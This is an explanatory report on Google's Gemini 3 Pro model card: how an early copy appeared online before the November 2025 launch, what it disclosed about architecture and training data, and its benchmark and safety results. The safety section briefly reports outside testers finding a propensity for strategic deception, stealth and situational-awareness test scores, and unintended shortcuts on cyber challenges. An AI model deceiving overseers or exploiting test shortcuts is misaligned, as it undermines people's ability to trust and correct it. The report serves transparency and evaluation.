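# The Gemini 3 Pro Model Card: Its Early Appearance Online and Its Capability Claims, November 2025

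## How the model card appeared before the launch on 18 November 2025

Gemini 3 Pro is an AI model that Google released on 18 November 2025. It accepts text, images, audio and video and answers in text. Google introduced it as its most advanced model for complex tasks. The model came with a model card, a short document in which a developer describes a model's design, training data, test results, limits and safety checks. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) promises "essential information on Gemini models, including known limitations, mitigation approaches, and safety performance", and adds that the company may revise a card from time to time.

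Google announced the model in the late morning, New York time. Some hours earlier, a version of the card (the "early copy") was already on Google's public file storage, where anyone with the address could open it. Google took it down the same day, but readers had already saved it, and it survives in an archive and on mirrors.

Most of those readers wanted one page, the table of benchmark results. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare models. Humanity's Last Exam, for instance, has 2,500 hard questions across more than a hundred subjects, and a model's score is the percentage it gets right. AI companies build their announcements around such scores, so anyone who sees the table early learns much of what the company plans to announce.

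### The late card for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google's previous top model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had drawn the opposite complaint because the company released it as a preview in late March 2025 without a model card. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, compared this with three earlier commitments. At the White House in July 2023, Google and other companies pledged to publish reports on every major public release more powerful than the state of the art, covering safety evaluations, significant limitations and the results of adversarial testing. Google made similar commitments under a G7 code of conduct in October 2023 and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. A spokesperson for Google DeepMind, the division that develops Gemini, told the reporters on 2 April that the company had tested the model before release and that documentation was "forthcoming", but none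 had appeared a week later.

The card arrived about three weeks after the preview and ran to six pages. Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called it "meager". He pointed in particular to the lack of results from red-teaming, in which testers try to trick a model into dangerous output, Kahn and Nolan (2025) reported in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*. Bankston thought that either Google had not finished its safety tests when it released the model, or it had finished them but now held back results until a model reached all users. Google said it was "inaccurate" to suggest that it had reneged on its commitments. It promised a fuller technical report once the final version was out, and said it would publish a more complete safety report once per "model family".

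Whether Google broke its promise depends largely on whether a preview counts as a release. If only the final version counts, Google had broken no promise and was even a little early. But anyone could use the preview through Google's AI Studio, a website for trying out its models, and Google was offering the model to college students across the United States. That looks a lot like a major public release, so the critics seem to have had the stronger argument.

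Gemini 3 Pro was also released under the preview label, according to Google Cloud's product documentation, *Gemini 3 Pro*. This time the official model card was available on launch day, when the programmer and blogger Simon Willison linked to it in *Trying out Gemini 3 Pro with audio transcription* (Willison, 2025). That was an improvement on the spring, and would have been even without the early copy.

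### The timeline in UTC

Google has not published when it uploaded the file, so the timeline has to come from records other people left. Three of these include a clock time that can be converted between time zones without ambiguity.

| UTC | New York | California | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11:11:03 | 6:11 a.m. | 3:11 a.m. | The Wayback Machine captures the card at Google's address |
| 12:16 | 7:16 a.m. | 4:16 a.m. | Time that the uploader of a Hugging Face mirror wrote beside the file |
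| 16:00 | 11:00 a.m. | 8:00 a.m. | Fortune and Semafor date their launch stories to this minute |

The earliest record of the card online comes from the Wayback Machine, a service of the Internet Archive that stores copies of web pages and files. The address of each copy includes the time of capture in UTC, written as fourteen digits. A commenter on the forum Hacker News, in the thread *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), linked to a copy with the digits 20251118111103, which is 11:11:03 on 18 November. The card was online by then, but it could have gone up minutes or hours earlier.

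The mirror's uploader wrote "date of publication Nov 18, 13:16 CET", which is presumably when the mirror itself went up. That time is 12:16 UTC, about 65 minutes after the capture, so it cannot be when the card first appeared. In the same note, the uploader wrote that Google had "yanked" the file. If the whole note dates from 12:16 UTC, Google removed the card within those 65 minutes, but the uploader could have added the remark later.

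There is no official clock time for the launch. The announcement, *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* (Hassabis, Kavukcuoglu and Pichai, 2025), and the Google Cloud documentation give only the date. The best evidence is the 11:00 a.m. Eastern timestamp on two press stories, Fortune's *Google releases its heavily hyped Gemini 3 AI in a sweeping rollout* (Goldman, 2025) and Semafor's *Google releases highly anticipated Gemini 3* (Albergotti, 2025). Both reporters had gathered material in advance. Goldman quotes a Google vice president from a press preview, and Albergotti interviewed two executives. The stories probably appeared at the same minute because of an embargo, an agreed time until which reporters hold their stories. That puts the launch at or very close to 16:00 UTC.

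The capture at 11:11:03 came about 4 hours and 49 minutes before the first launch stories at 16:00. The card had been public for that long, plus however long the file had been up before the capture.

The model card preceded the model by somewhat less time than it preceded the announcement, because people could use Gemini 3 Pro before Google announced it. *Gemini 3 model card leaked* (Kellogg, 2025), a running thread on the social network Bluesky by the software engineer Tim Kellogg, records the order of events. Google's link to the card was already dead when he first posted. He found the archived copy about an hour later, and about an hour after that he shared a report that the model was live in AI Studio, with prices. He then linked the official announcement. Hacker News users held a separate discussion the same day, *Gemini 3 Pro Preview Live in AI Studio* (2025).

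One other timestamp may conflict with this timeline. The Chinese financial news service Wallstreetcn covered the card in *Google Gemini 3.0 Pro model card released* (2025), stamped 16:02 on 18 November with no time zone. If that is Chinese time, the story appeared at 08:02 UTC, and the card was online three hours before anyone archived it. If it is UTC, the story appeared two minutes after the American launch stories. It describes the launch as still "about to" happen, which fits the earlier time. But a document that caused this much excitement would probably have left some other trace in those three hours, and none has turned up. More likely, someone wrote the story before the launch and the site posted it just after.

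### How the copies spread

It is unknown how the first reader found the file. Its name was the model's name followed by "Model-Card", and it was in a folder called "Model-Cards", so someone who knew where Google kept its earlier cards could have guessed the address. Anyone with the address of a file in public storage can open it, even if no web page links to it.

A post on X by a user called cheaty did a lot to spread the news. According to BGR's *Gemini 3 Pro Benchmark Scores Leaked Before Launch* (2025), the post included a screenshot of the benchmark table, a link to Google's address, and an archived copy for download. The archived copy mattered most once Google had deleted the original. One Hacker News commenter had seen the file on Reddit earlier in the day, also from the Wayback Machine.

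The Hacker News link at first pointed to a different copy, which Topfi, in *Gemini 3 Pro AI Model Card Documentation*, had submitted on pixeldrain, a free and anonymous file host. A reader in Spain found that their internet provider blocked the site, and a reader in Italy got a warning about child abuse material instead of the card. The creator of pixeldrain explained in the discussion, *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), that both blocks were long-standing and that the Italian police had never answered his emails. The Spanish reader got through by switching to another DNS resolver, the service that translates a site's name into a network address.

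The most useful copy has been the one on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets. Its uploader labelled it a mirror of the "pre-release model card", gave the original Google address, and warned that the real release would make it outdated within hours. Readers can compare it with what Google published afterwards because it includes the full text.

Many people never opened the PDF and saw only retyped copies of its table, which were mostly accurate. Kellogg's transcription gives both Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from Google's competitor Anthropic, a score of 0.147 on a document-reading test where the Hacker News version has 0.145. A Hacker News user introduced worse errors by adding a column for GPT-5.1 Thinking, the version of OpenAI's model that reasons at length before it answers, and having an AI fill in the numbers, which were wrong. A second user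 then concluded that Google was comparing its model with weakened rivals and called it a scandal. Later, a third user pointed to the public leaderboard of one of the tests, which showed that the figure Google had printed for GPT-5.1 was already the Thinking version's score.

### Reasons to think it was real

Unverifiable and perhaps fake leaks were common that autumn. In mid-October an image circulated that seemed to show an internal Google schedule, with the Gemini 3 announcement set for 22 October. 9to5Google (2025) advised readers to be skeptical because the image had no clear digital trail. Gemini 3 did not appear on that date. This does not prove the image was fake, since the schedule could have changed, but there was never anything to check it against.

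The early copy's web address connected it to Google. The file was in a storage "bucket", a container for a customer's files, called "deepmind-media". Only a bucket's owner and the people the owner authorises can add files to it, and a Hacker News commenter recalled that DeepMind's official website had used this one before. The domain alone proved little, because Google rents storage to anybody and customers' files can sit under the same domain as Google's own. The official version of Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* confirms the connection. It links to Google's technical report on Gemini 2.5 in the same bucket, and it sits at exactly the address that the Hugging Face uploader had recorded for the early copy.

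Another commenter reported that the title stored in the PDF was "[Gemini 3 Pro] External Model Card - November 18, 2025 - v2". "External" suggests that Google had prepared the text for the public, and "v2" suggests that there was at least one earlier draft. The commenter took the date as confirmation that the launch would come that day, and it did. The title supports the document's authenticity but doesn't prove it, since a forger could have typed the same title and picked the right date. Prediction markets already expected a release on the 18th.

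BGR also noticed that the table included scores for GPT-5.1, which OpenAI had released only days before, so someone had compiled the table very recently. This too is weaker evidence than the bucket. For a reader on the morning of the 18th, the address was close to decisive evidence that the card was genuine, and by the afternoon Google had confirmed it was genuine by publishing its own card.

### The first public trace of Antigravity

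After weeks of hints and rumours, Google had presumably accepted that people knew about Gemini 3, but the early copy of the model card also revealed an unannounced product, "Google Antigravity". The card listed it as one of the channels through which customers would get the model, along with the Gemini app, Google's cloud services, AI Studio and the search feature AI Mode.

Nobody on Hacker News knew what Google Antigravity was. The name in the card linked to a documentation page that, at the time, redirected to Google's home page. People guessed that it was a faster model, an alternative to Google Search, a light wearable device, or a game product. The best guess was that Google was building a rival to AI code editors. The commenter inferred this from an animated image of a floating laptop, which the former head of Windsurf, a company that makes such an editor, had posted after moving to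 Google. Someone else found an organisation named Google-Antigravity on the code-hosting site GitHub, created two weeks earlier, on 4 November.

The guess that Antigravity was a code editor was right. The Decoder's *Analysts say Google now leads the AI performance race* describes it as a software development platform in which AI agents have direct access to the editor, the terminal and the browser, and plan, carry out and check programming tasks on their own. Smith (2025), in *Gemini 3 and Antigravity, explained*, confirms that Google released it together with Gemini 3. During the day, the documentation page had begun to show a description of the product before anyone on the forum had an announcement to go by. The early copy gave away the product's name shortly before Google announced it, but most readers who saw the name could do nothing with it.

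### What the press made of it

News outlets covering the card before the launch had to decide how far to trust it. BGR, a consumer technology site, judged that the document "appears to be genuine" and discussed the scores with some enthusiasm. It also warned that the figures would not be official until Google launched the model and released the final card, which might contain updated scores. The warning was sensible because Google reserves the right, in the card itself, to update its model cards.

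Wallstreetcn, by contrast, wrote that Google's official website had released the card ahead of the launch, as if this were a planned first step, and never mentioned that the file had disappeared. For its readers, who are mainly investors, it led with the model's results on images, video and screenshots, and quoted a securities analyst on what these could do for Google's search and office products. It also wrongly reported that the model had not reached the alert threshold in any of the risk areas that Google tests. In the early copy, Google had written "Alert threshold met" for cybersecurity, arguably the most newsworthy line in the card's safety section. The model had not reached the critical capability level, a higher threshold at which Google thinks a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company takes countermeasures.

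Goldman's coverage of the launch gave the early copy one sentence, describing an "early-morning leak" that had developers posting on X "as though Santa had arrived early", before turning to the rollout. It was early morning in the United States, but past 11 a.m. in London. Albergotti did not mention the episode.

The word "leak" does not quite fit, because Google itself had placed the file on a public server. No insider is known to have passed anything on, and the uploader of the Hugging Face mirror called the card "officially published". Some people outside Google had permission to use the model early. Willison mentions a few days of preview access through AI Studio. Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder who had since left the company, also tried the model through early access, according to a post quoted in the essay *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine*. Nothing connects either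 of them, or the reporters at the press preview, with the early copy of the card.

### Whether it was an accident

The claim that Google uploaded the file by mistake comes from a Hacker News commenter, who wrote that it was "accidentally pushed a little early". The commenter gave no source and may have inferred this from the file's removal. Google has made no known public statement about the early copy. A Google spokesperson answered Goldman by email on launch day, but the answers, which Goldman quotes at length, concern web publishers and search traffic. It is not clear from her story whether she asked about the card.

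Some kind of accident is still the most plausible explanation. If Google had wanted to tease the launch, it would have had little reason to delete the file, and even less to reveal Antigravity in a list of distribution channels without explaining what it was. But the mistake may have been smaller than "accidentally pushed" implies. Somebody has to upload the card before the launch page can link to it, and a file in a public bucket is readable as soon as it is uploaded. An employee could have uploaded the card on purpose, as a normal part of launch preparation, and not expected strangers to find it before the launch page went live.

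## What the card said about the model and its training data

Outside the benchmark table, the card describes what kind of model Gemini 3 Pro is, its training data and its safety test results. A copy of the official card stored in March 2026 (the "revised card") shows that Google later reworded some of these passages but left most of the text unchanged.

### What kind of model it is

Google writes in the early copy that Gemini 3 Pro is not a modified or fine-tuned version of an earlier model. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, usually on a smaller, more specialised dataset. This probably means Google trained Gemini 3 Pro from scratch instead of continuing from Gemini 2.5 Pro.

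The statement is narrower than it may seem. It appears under the label "Model dependencies", which is also a field in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), a form on which AI companies must summarise their training data for the EU. In that field, a company names any general-purpose model already on the EU market that it modified to make the new one. Reusing an older model's architecture, code or data doesn't count as modification, and neither does training on text that an older model wrote, which the Commission classes as synthetic data. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), Gemini 3 Pro learned to imitate examples of step-by-step thinking written by other reasoning models, not people. Google does not name those models.

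The model can take in up to 1 million tokens at a time and produce up to 64,000. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one, and the model also converts pictures and sound into tokens. The developer page *Gemini 3 Pro Preview* gives the exact limits as 1,048,576 input tokens and 65,536 output tokens. The knowledge cutoff is January 2025, so at launch the model had no information about the previous ten months unless it could look things up.

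Google trained the model on its own chips, Tensor Processing Units (TPUs). The training software was JAX, a library for numerical computing, and ML Pathways, a system that coordinates work across many chips. Most of the card's hardware passage describes the advantages of TPUs in general.

### How a sparse mixture-of-experts model works

Google calls the architecture a sparse mixture-of-experts transformer. A transformer is the type of neural network behind most current language models. It represents each token as a list of numbers, called a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. A typical layer has an attention part, where each token's vector takes in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward part, where the network processes each vector separately. Training adjusts numbers called parameters, and in an ordinary "dense" transformer, every token uses all the parameters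 in the feed-forward part.

In a mixture-of-experts model, several parallel networks, the "experts", replace the single feed-forward network in some or all layers. A small component called a router chooses which experts to use for each token. Take an invented layer with eight experts that uses two per token, and suppose it is processing the word "bank" in "the river bank":

1. The attention part has already mixed in information from "river", so the vector for "bank" reflects the context.
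2. The router computes a score for each expert from this vector. Expert 3 gets 2.0, expert 7 gets 1.0, and the others get less.
3. The router keeps the top two and converts their scores into weights that add up to one. Expert 3 gets e² / (e² + e¹), or about 0.73, and expert 7 gets the remaining 0.27.
4. Experts 3 and 7 process the vector. The other six do no work for this token.
5. The layer adds 0.73 times expert 3's output to 0.27 times expert 7's output and passes the result on.

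The next word may go to a different pair of experts. The router and the experts are trained together, and nobody assigns the experts subjects. An expert's specialty need not match any human category.

Now suppose that each expert has 1 billion parameters and the rest of the model, which every token uses, has 2 billion. With 8 experts, the model has 10 billion parameters in total, but each token uses only 4 billion. If the designers increase the number of experts to 64, the total rises to 66 billion and each token still uses 4 billion. Computation per token depends mainly on the parameters in use, so it stays about the same even though the model is more than six times as large. This is what Google means when it writes that such models "decouple total model capacity from computation and serving cost per token". The larger model does need more memory, because the operator has to store all 66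 billion parameters.

The mid-2025 card *Gemini 2.5 Flash* gives the same explanation and includes a sentence crediting "developments to the model architecture" for better performance. Google repeats that sentence for Gemini 3 Pro without describing the developments.

### What the card leaves out

The card does not give the total parameter count, the number of experts or how many of them each token uses, so the example used invented numbers for these. Google also leaves out the amount of computation used in training, the training time, the number of chips and the size of the dataset. Outsiders therefore cannot calculate from the card what the model cost to train or what it costs to run.

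Google had already defended some of these omissions for Gemini 2.5 Pro, in answers to Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), which scores AI companies on openness. CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* reproduces the answers. Google argued that figures for computation and parameters, taken together, could reveal its approach to competitors and help bad actors. It also argued that detailed reports on training data would make it easier to "poison" the data by planting material that makes a model misbehave. That is a fair reason not to publish a list of sources, but Google gave no reason for withholding the size of the dataset or the length of training.

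Google gave less detail about hardware for Gemini 3 Pro than for Gemini 2.5. The Gemini 3 Pro card mentions only "TPUs", while the Gemini 2.5 technical report, which Stanford CRFM quotes, specifies the chip generation (TPUv5p) and mentions several groups of 8,960 chips each.

### The training data and how Google filtered it

Training has two broad stages. In pre-training, the model learns from a very large, general dataset, which for Gemini 3 Pro included web documents, text, code, images, audio and video. In post-training, the developer uses smaller datasets to teach it to follow instructions and reason well. This stage included reinforcement learning, in which a model tries answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Google mentions data on multi-step reasoning, problem-solving and theorem-proving.

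The card then lists six sources. Google gave slightly more detail about them in July 2026 in its *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which follows the Commission's form.

| Source in the card | Detail in the 2026 summary |
|---|---|
| Public datasets that anyone can download | Educational, government, legal and research material; Google names no dataset |
| Data from web crawlers | The same four sectors, with a link to a list of Google's crawlers; Google names no website |
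| Commercially licensed data | Google names no licensor, and the form does not ask for one |
| User data from Google products and from use of the model | Chats with the Gemini app, as an example |
| Data that Google acquires or generates in its business, or gets from its workforce | Nothing further |
| Synthetic data, which AI models generate | The Gemini 3 family, and possibly internal models |

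The summary covers every model in the "Gemini 3 Pro family", including some released months later, so parts of it may not apply to the original model. For instance, the first Gemini 3 model could hardly have been trained on data from publicly available Gemini 3 models, since none had been released yet.

Before training, Google removed duplicates and filtered the data for safety and quality. It also honoured robots.txt, the file website owners use to tell crawlers which pages to avoid. For safety, Google filtered pornographic and violent content, and anything that breaks laws on child sexual abuse material, "on a case-by-case basis". It does not give the criteria or the amount removed.

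### Whether it was more open than earlier cards

Near the top of the card, Google writes that it includes "more essential information" than previous model cards did. That is true, though the difference is small. The data section of Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview* (2025), the card from April, describes the kinds of data and then the filtering, without listing sources. The new card adds a list of six sources, which follows the categories in the Commission's form so closely that Google probably wrote it with the form in mind.

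For its December 2025 index, Stanford CRFM asked which of seven methods Google used to acquire data, such as crawling, licensing or generating it with models, and gave the company's answer a score of 0. Google had introduced the answer with "for example", so the scorers could not tell whether it was complete. The answer had much the same wording as the early copy, including the phrase "vetted instruction tuning data".

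But that score was for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists "Gemini 2.5" as Google's entry. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) note in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* that all scores were final before one of them joined Google in October, the month before Gemini 3 Pro came out. The new list of sources covers nearly all of Stanford's seven methods, so the card might well have earned that point. It would still have scored 0 on dataset size, training compute and "basic model properties", which include the model's size.

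Since 2 August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required a public summary of training data for each new general-purpose model by the time it goes on the EU market. The European Commission wants companies to name the large public datasets they used and to list the top 10 percent of crawled domains by volume of content. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025), an opinion piece by Zuzanna Warso and Paul Keller from three weeks after the launch, quotes the card's six sources in full and objects that they fall far short of this level of detail. It also calls the passage largely consistent with what Google had published before, which understates what the new list adds. Its legal objection is correct. Although a model card is not the document the law requires, Warso and Keller had found no proper summary from Google either.

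The summary that Google did publish is labelled version 1 and was last updated on 2 July 2026, a month before the EU could start imposing fines. Much of it repeats the card. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), an Irish research group, gives the summary a C+ for transparency and a C for usefulness in *GPAI Training Transparency*. AIAL's *Overview of Quality Assessment Findings* gives the part on public datasets scores of 6 and 0 out of 100. Google's competitors do about as badly overall. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, for example, has a C+ and a D+. AIAL found in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) that no provider had named the specific websites it crawled.

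The summary's one clue about size is that Google ticked the box for more than 10 trillion tokens of text, the highest of three bands, according to Maynard's *EU AI Act*, a dataset compiled from such summaries. This tells readers very little, because a small open model with 3 billion parameters is in the same band, as Maynard points out in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal*, and nobody audits the answers.

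### What Google changed after the early copy

Leaving the benchmark scores aside, these are the differences of substance between the text that Google took down on 18 November and the card that Google had at the same address in March 2026:

| Passage | Early copy | Revised card |
|---|---|---|
| Model description | No mention of Deep Think | "Gemini 3 Pro now features Deep Think mode" |
| Code in pre-training | "code (various programming languages)" | "code" |
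| Post-training data | "vetted instruction tuning data", multimodal pairs of instructions and responses, human preference data, tool-use data | "different types of instruction tuning data", reinforcement learning data, human-preference data |
| Harmful manipulation | "did not near alert thresholds" | "does not reach alert thresholds" |
| Safety tests | No mention of Deep Think | Two sentences reporting that results with Deep Think were consistent with the original ones |

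Google also corrected some grammar and changed the address of the page on its evaluation methods.

The change to the post-training data looks like a correction. The sentence in the early copy is identical to the one in the Gemini 2.5 Pro card from April, so somebody had probably copied it and not yet updated it. The revised card still has another leftover, a footnote to the safety results that refers to "the 2.5 Flash-Lite model card". The new sentence fits better with the one after it, on reinforcement learning, which is the same in both versions. Google also claims less in the new sentence. It says the data "included" certain types, rather than "consisted of" them, and no longer describes any of the data as vetted. The rewording is not evidence that the training itself changed.

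The new wording on manipulation is also weaker, since a model can stay below a threshold and still be close to it. But Google's results do not seem to have been worse, because in the safety framework report Google DeepMind uses the new wording in the summary table and keeps "did not near alert thresholds" in the body.

No copy of the official card from launch day has turned up, so the date of each change is unknown. A year later, Google DeepMind's index, *Model cards*, still had "Updated 18 November 2025", the launch date, beside this card. The sentences about Deep Think, an optional mode that uses more computation on each answer, were probably added later. Google announced Deep Think at the launch but released it afterwards, and the phrases "now features" and "original Gemini 3 Pro assessment" seem to have been written after that release. If so, Google edited the card without updating the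 date. The wording on manipulation is probably older, because the safety framework report already had it in a copy archived on 19 November.

### The safety results

Google DeepMind tests its models for severe risks under a policy called the Frontier Safety Framework. Gemini 3 Pro did not reach a critical capability level in any of the five areas tested: weapons of mass destruction, cybersecurity, harmful manipulation, AI research, and misalignment (the risk that a model undermines human control).

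In cybersecurity, the model met the alert threshold but not the critical level. It solved 11 of 12 hard challenges from an older set and none of 13 newer ones from end to end. Both figures were already in the early copy. The older challenges test single steps, such as writing an exploit for a known weakness, while the newer ones simulate a whole attack. Google DeepMind reports that Gemini 2.5 models solved 6 of the same 12, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had already met the alert threshold. The count of 11 is generous because the testers ran between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded, and because the model found an unintended shortcut on two challenges.

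In the longer report, Google DeepMind writes that outside testers saw "a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances". Neither version of the card mentions this finding. The company considered severe harm very unlikely because the model was poor at acting by stealth and at understanding its own situation. On misalignment, the card gives only the scores for those two abilities, which were 1 of 4 on the stealth challenges and 3 of 11 on situational awareness.

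### Later cards that depend on this one

Google has since built a family of models on Gemini 3 Pro, and it often refers readers to this card instead of describing each model in full. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Model Card*, from March 2026, refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card for architecture, training dataset and data processing. Its *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* also links to the Gemini 3 Pro card.

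Other models are linked to Gemini 3 Pro through intermediate models. Gemini 3 Flash builds on Gemini 3 Pro, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025), and Gemini 3.5 Flash builds on Gemini 3 Flash, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026). *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) refers readers to the Gemini 3.6 Flash card for the architecture of the August 2026 model, and *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) names 3.7 Flash as the model's basis. According to the technology site tbreak, Gemini 3.8 Flash has knowledge up to March 2026 in some domains but only up to January 2025, the old cutoff, in others.

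Whatever Google left out of the Gemini 3 Pro card is therefore missing for its successors too, unless a later card supplies it. Google has shut down the preview version of Gemini 3 Pro that it launched in November 2025, but the 3.1 cards still link to the address where the early copy of the card first appeared. Readers who follow those links see whichever version Google has posted there at the time.

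## The benchmark table in the early copy and at the launch

Google's benchmark table, on page 4 of the early copy, compared Gemini 3 Pro with Gemini 2.5 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 on 20 benchmarks. Gemini 3 Pro came first on 19 and lost narrowly on the other, a programming test. Its leads ranged from less than one percentage point to more than thirty.

### Humanity's Last Exam, ARC-AGI-2 and GPQA Diamond

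The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI built Humanity's Last Exam from questions that specialists submitted. One sample question asks how many paired tendons a certain small bone supports in hummingbirds. The organisers tried each proposed question on the leading models of the time, threw out most of those the models could answer, and had experts review the rest. About a quarter of the questions are multiple choice, and the others need a short, exact answer, such as a number or a name. Another AI model compares each response with the official answer, and there is no partial credit. In the "no tools" condition, where the model may not search the web or run code, Gemini 3 Pro scored 37.5%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 21.6%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 13.7% and GPT-5.1 26.5%.

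ARC-AGI-2, from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, requires almost no knowledge. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the same unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. In a very simple task, each shape might take the colour of the square next to it, but real tasks usually combine several rules. The model must then apply what it has inferred to a new grid. It has two attempts, and an attempt counts only if every cell is right. The foundation kept only tasks that at least two people had solved within two attempts. Gemini 3 Pro scored 31.1%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 4.9%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 13.6% and GPT-5.1 17.6%. Google marked these scores "ARC Prize Verified", which means that the foundation ran the test itself.

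GPQA Diamond has 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Each has four options, so guessing would score about 25%. People who had a PhD or were working towards one wrote the questions. Other specialists in the same field then tried them. So did skilled people from other fields, who could search the web and typically spent more than half an hour on each question. The Diamond set consists of questions that specialists got right and most outsiders got wrong. Gemini 3 Pro scored 91.9%, compared with 88.1% for GPT-5.1, 86.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

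In the launch announcement, Hassabis and colleagues cited Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA Diamond as evidence of "PhD-level reasoning". The phrase fairly describes the questions, but every question has a short answer that somebody already knows, and most of the work in a PhD does not consist of answering such questions.

### Other results in the table

These launch figures for nine more benchmarks come from Google's product page for Gemini 3 Pro. Only GPT-5.1's score on MMMU-Pro differed in the early copy.

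| Benchmark | Task | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025, no tools | School competition mathematics | 95.0% | 88.0% | 87.0% | 94.0% |
| AIME 2025, with code execution | Same problems | 100% | – | 100% | – |
| MathArena Apex | Very hard competition problems | 23.4% | 0.5% | 1.6% | 1.0% |
| MMMU-Pro | University-level questions with images | 81.0% | 68.0% | 68.0% | 76.0% |
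| ScreenSpot-Pro | Locating an item in a screenshot | 72.7% | 11.4% | 36.2% | 3.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Resolving issues in real software | 76.2% | 59.6% | 77.2% | 76.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Jobs on a computer's command line | 54.2% | 32.6% | 42.8% | 47.6% |
| Vending-Bench 2 | Running a simulated business | $5,478.16 | $573.64 | $3,838.74 | $1,473.43 |
| SimpleQA Verified | Short factual questions, from memory | 72.1% | 54.5% | 29.3% | 34.9% |
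| MRCR v2, 128,000 tokens | Telling apart eight similar items in a long text | 77.0% | 58.0% | 47.1% | 61.6% |
| MRCR v2, 1 million tokens | Same task, longer text | 26.3% | 16.4% | not supported | not supported |

The jump on MathArena Apex attracted a lot of attention. *Google Gemini 3 Benchmarks*, a blog post by the software company Vellum, describes it as more than twentyfold. But Apex has only twelve problems, and each model tried each problem 16 times, for 192 attempts. The four percentages in the table correspond to 45, 1, 3 and 2 correct answers. Gemini 3 Pro clearly solved problems that its rivals could hardly solve at all, but a few problems could account for the whole difference.

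In Vending-Bench 2, a model runs a simulated vending machine business for a year, and its score is the money it has at the end, averaged over several runs. The model has to negotiate with suppliers and cope with refunds, late deliveries, bad weather and scammers, according to Sherwood News' *Gemini 3 is insanely good at visual reasoning*. Andon Labs, the company behind the benchmark, said Gemini won because it kept negotiating, or looked for another supplier, until it got a reasonable price. GPT-5.1 was apparently too trusting. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy would earn about $63,000 in a year, more than ten times what Gemini made.

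Gemini 3 Pro accepts up to 1 million tokens, but its MRCR v2 results suggest that it may lose track of what is in a text that long. Its score fell from 77.0%, an average over texts of up to 128,000 tokens, to 26.3% at the full million. The huge context window may therefore help less with coding than one Hacker News commenter expected, who thought it would make the model much better than a rival of equal code quality. The table lists the 1-million-token test as "not supported" for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is a little harsh, because Anthropic was offering a 1-million-token window as a beta feature and Willison lists a separate price for Claude inputs above 200,000 tokens.

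### How much the small gaps mean

Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 77.2% on SWE-bench Verified, ahead of GPT-5.1 at 76.3% and Gemini 3 Pro at 76.2%. The benchmark has 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. The model changes the code to fix each issue, and automated tests check whether the change works. One reader on Hacker News wrote that Claude was "still king" and that the models seemed to have hit a wall, and another called Gemini "significantly behind". On AIME with code execution, Gemini and Claude tied at 100%.

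A third reader answered with a calculation of the sampling error. The 500 tasks can be treated as a sample from a much larger pool of similar tasks. If a model would solve a share *p* of the whole pool, then its score on *n* tasks will fall within this margin of *p* about 95% of the time:

margin = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

With *p* = 0.77 and *n* = 500, the standard error is 0.0188 and the margin of error is 3.7 percentage points either way. The gap between Claude and Gemini is 1 point, or five tasks.

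This treats each score separately, although both models attempted the same tasks. A task-by-task comparison can be more precise, but it would not give strong evidence that Claude is better. The evidence would be strongest if Claude solved every task Gemini solved and five more. Even then, if the two models were equally good, all five disagreements would favor the same model one time in 16, the same chance as five coin tosses all landing the same way. In practice, the models probably disagreed on many more tasks, in both directions, which would weaken the evidence.

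GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions, so the same formula gives margins of 3.8 points for Gemini 3 Pro and 4.5 points for GPT-5.1. The margin for the difference between their scores is the square root of the sum of the two squared margins, or 5.9 points. Gemini's lead of 3.8 points, or seven or eight questions, is smaller than that. The table below repeats the calculation for five other benchmarks, comparing Gemini with the best-scoring model from another company. The question count for MMMU-Pro comes from Interfaze's *Multimodal understanding*, a vendor's leaderboard.

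| Benchmark | Questions or tasks | Gemini 3 Pro's lead | Margin for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | 2,500 | 11.0 points | 2.6 |
| MMMU-Pro, launch figures | about 1,730 | 5.0 points | 2.7 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 120 | 13.5 points | 10.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 3.8 points | 5.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | −1.0 point | 5.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 89 | 6.6 points | 14.7 |

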